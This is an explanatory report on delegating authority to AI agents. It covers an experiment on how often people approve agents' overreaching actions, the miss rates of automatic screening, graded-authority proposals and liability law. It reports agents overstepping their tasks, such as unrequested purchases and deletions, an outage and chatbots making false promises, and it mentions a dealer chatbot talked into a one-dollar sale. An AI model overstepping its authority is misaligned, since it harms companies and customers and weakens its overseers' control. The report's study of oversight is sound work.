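| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision until the assistant asked, and then they usually agreed. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group.

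Both actions the assistant attempted in the private information category were overreach, so a rule of "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything legitimate, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. The others' choice was understandable, because they did not know what the assistant would attempt, and "never" is risky for someone who may later want help with a bank statement.

Yan found an adjusted difference of 20 percentage points between own rules and approval of each action. This difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between own rules and automatic screening did not. Yan also added participants to the third group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among participants who had joined before the addition.

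It is less clear why people who set their own rules approved so much. They saw only the actions they had marked "ask", so someone who had refused all access to private messages never got a request for it. That explains part of the 67 per cent but not all of it, because this group let through 60 per cent of overreach even when automatic refusals are counted. Perhaps they felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment did not test this.

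Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Adding $12 of travel insurance may be a good idea even if nobody asked for it, and a person who approves it has extended the task. But people also approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions that they had said, minutes earlier, the assistant should never take. The case for such approvals is also weaker in a company, where an employee who approves an agent's purchase is spending the employer's money and may have no right to extend the task.

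The screening model in the second group flagged all seven cases of overreach, but people still let nearly half of the overreach through. If the system had refused everything the model flagged, it would have blocked all the overreach, along with three of the 11 required actions. That is probably too strict for a holiday booking, but a company might accept it for payments to new suppliers, where a delay costs less than a fraud.

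### What gets through in 1,000 actions

In the experiment, 39 per cent of the actions were overreach, far more than most people would tolerate from an agent in real use. The table takes the shares of actions that went through in the experiment and applies them to 1,000 actions with different amounts of overreach. For users' own rules, it uses the overall share of 60 per cent, because some actions ran or stopped automatically.

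| Overreach in 1,000 actions | Gets through with approval of each action | With automatic screening | With users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 50 | 20 | 23 | 30 |
| 389, as in the experiment | 157 | 179 | 235 |

If five of the 50 actions cannot be undone, and a person has a 40 per cent chance of approving each, the chance that at least one goes through is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent. Approval reduces how often an agent does lasting damage, but an agent that keeps working will eventually do some. The participants had nothing at stake and may have clicked faster than they would at work. But they made at most 18 decisions, and an employee who answers hundreds of requests a week may become less careful.

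In "How We Built Claude Code Auto Mode" (2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 93 per cent of its coding agent's requests in real use. Like the loan officers' agreement with a credit score, this figure does not show how carefully people checked, because most requests are harmless.

Anthropic responded with automatic screening that blocks risky actions without asking the user first. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its task. That is better than the people in Yan's experiment did, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and its cases were different and possibly easier.

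Another 2026 study by Anthropic, "Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice", found that new users let the coding agent run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. With experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This may work well for code that a programmer can restore from an earlier version, but it is a poor safeguard against a deletion that takes a second, because the person watching may step in too late, as happened in the Tempe crash.

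The same study estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions were irreversible. If that is roughly right, a company that asks for approval only before such actions would send its staff about eight requests per 1,000 actions, few enough to read. Someone still has to classify the actions correctly. Yan also tested a language model that sorted software tools into categories such as spending and deleting. A "never" rule failed to block 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked, or 11 per cent when the system sent uncertain cases to a person. A model can suggest the classification, but for the most dangerous actions a person should set it in the payment system or the database itself.

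### Proposals for graded authority

A company could instead give an agent more authority for some tasks than for others. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind define delegation as splitting up a job and also transferring authority, settling who is responsible and accountable, and making the limits clear. They list features of a task that should determine how much freedom the agent gets. Two of the most useful are how easily someone can verify the result and whether anyone can undo it. An agent might draft an email alone, because a draft is easy to check and throw away, but need approval to send it, because a sent email cannot be recalled.

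Tomašev and colleagues also worry about agents that pass work to other agents. Suppose a shop's agent asks a courier's agent whether a parcel is lost, and that agent asks a third one that reads the depot's records. Each may carry out a reasonable-looking request without question, and a small misunderstanding at the start can lead to a wrong payment. They want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them, even when no rule forbids the action. Too many such questions would bring back the approval problem, so agents would have to be selective about when they ask.

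Armesto and Kolb propose a more exact boundary, which they call a delegation envelope. It contains every action that passes four tests:

1. The action is what the person asked for.
2. The agent relied on permitted, up-to-date evidence.
3. It used a permitted method.
4. It has the authority to take the action.

An agent may act alone within set limits. At the edge of those limits it must request approval, and beyond them it must pass the decision on or do nothing. For example, an agent may rebook an employee's flight without approval if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200.

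Often nobody can be certain that an action passes all four tests. Armesto and Kolb therefore let the agent act when

probability that all four tests hold ≥ required confidence,

where the required confidence rises with the harm the action could do. Say a shop requires 80 per cent for drafting a reply and 95 per cent for paying a refund. If each test holds with a probability of 98 per cent, independently of the others, all four hold with a probability of 0.98⁴, or about 92 per cent. The agent may draft the reply but not pay the refund, even though it is nearly sure on every single point.

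The formula depends on accurate probabilities. If the agent estimates them itself, an overconfident agent will give itself more authority, and the envelope stops being a hard limit. Armesto and Kolb also acknowledge that a well-drawn envelope doesn't make the company's policy a good one. Robodebt's software, for example, might have passed all four tests under the department's own rules.

In January 2026 Singapore's government published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Its four parts ask organisations to assess and limit risks before deploying an agent, keep people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. It recommends human approval before important steps, such as irreversible actions, and warns that people who have to approve too many actions may stop paying attention. It also asks organisations to divide responsibilities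 among their own teams and their suppliers. That makes it more practical than the other two proposals for a manager setting up an agent, although it leaves organisations to set the actual limits.

None of the three proposals includes a trial showing that companies that follow it have fewer accidents. Armesto and Kolb state that they report no new evidence, and both are executives at a company that develops related products. Google DeepMind's proposal is likewise a design for others to build on. Some parts of these schemes have been used or tested. Companies have restricted the permissions of accounts and programs for decades, and Yan's experiment tested approvals and user-written rules, with discouraging results. A company that adopts one of these schemes should therefore start with the enforced permissions and treat the finer grading as an experiment.

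### Who answers to the customer

A company's internal limits on its representatives do not automatically bind people outside it. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, distinguishes between actual and apparent authority. Actual authority is the power the company has given its representative. Apparent authority exists when the company's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the representative has a power.

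Suppose a shop privately tells a clerk never to promise more than $100, and the clerk promises a customer $300. The clerk had no actual authority to promise that much. But the shop put the clerk behind the service desk, and the customer had no way of knowing about the limit, so a court may well hold the shop to the promise.

Software is not legally an agent in this sense, at least in the United States. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. This does not help the shop much, because a promise made through its instrument is the shop's promise. Most American states also have a law that lets software form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did.

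In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal ordered the airline to pay for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. It found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an inaccurate statement made carelessly, and reasonable reliance that causes a loss. It did not need agency law to reach this result. The airline pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal replied that a customer need not check one part of a website against another. The tribunal's decisions do not bind the courts, but its reasoning would apply to many chatbots.

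The requirement that belief be reasonable also protects companies. In December 2023 a man got a California Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a car worth tens of thousands of dollars for one dollar. He could hardly claim he believed the dealer meant it. A customer who asks an ordinary question and gets a plausible wrong answer has a much stronger case.

A cap in the payment system does not limit what the refund agent can promise. The agent may be unable to pay $300 but still tell a customer in writing that the money is on its way. The shop could let the agent mention an amount only after the payment system has accepted that amount, or have the agent send offers from a fixed template.

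More recent law mostly prevents defendants from using the excuse that the AI acted on its own. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it was careful or that somebody else was at fault.

Suppliers may also have to answer directly for what their software does. Derek Mobley, who had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday, sued it for discrimination. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because its software allegedly did part of the employers' hiring work by rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join. The rulings do not establish that Workday discriminated.

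A further dispute is over whose permission an agent needs. In March 2026 another federal judge in California ordered the company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of Amazon customers' accounts. The customers had agreed to let the agent in, but the judge thought Amazon would probably succeed in arguing that the agent needed Amazon's permission too. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. If Amazon's argument prevails, employees who give an agent a password may be sharing access they have no right to share.

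### A named owner or a shared responsibility

Inside the company, a person has to answer for the agent's work, since the agent can't be fired. DeBardeleben concludes from this that the company, because it is liable, must put controls in place before the agent acts, and that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. A second copy of the same model would be a weak check, because it may make the same mistake.

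The simplest arrangement is a named owner for each agent. The owner knows what the agent is for, sets its permissions, reads its logs and explains its mistakes. If nobody is named, each team may leave the work to another, like the two overseers in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example.

The argument against a single owner is that much of the agent's behaviour is outside that person's control. The supplier trains the model, writes part of its instructions and may update it. If an update makes the refund agent accept claims it used to refuse, the owner did not cause the loss and may not know about the change. Making the supplier share responsibility gives it a reason to test its updates and warn customers about them.

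Sharing decisions also gives each side someone else to blame. Amazon was both the supplier and the user of Kiro, yet it still attributed the outage to the user's configuration, stressing that users "need to configure which actions Kiro can take". Another company that lost a system to Kiro could expect the same response, and might struggle to prove that its settings were adequate.

A fair division of blame holds each side responsible for what it can control. The supplier should answer for changes to the model, for safeguards that do not work as it described, and for known faults it kept quiet about. The company should answer for the permissions it granted, the data it supplied and the caps it left out. The named owner still has to explain the company's part, including why it chose that supplier. The owner therefore needs the right to cut off the agent's access without asking anyone, and to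 delay an update until somebody has tested it. If the owner lacks these rights, a manager with more authority should take over the role.

European law will soon make suppliers liable for some harm regardless of their contracts. New product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. A person injured by a defect will be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The rules also cover damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses, so they would not help a shop whose agent paid the wrong refunds.

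The shop would have to rely on its contract. Suppose the supplier accepts that its update caused half of the $57,000 loss, or $28,500, but the contract limits its liability to a year's fees of $12,000. The shop recovers $12,000 and bears the remaining $45,000. The daily cap would have kept the whole loss below $2,000.
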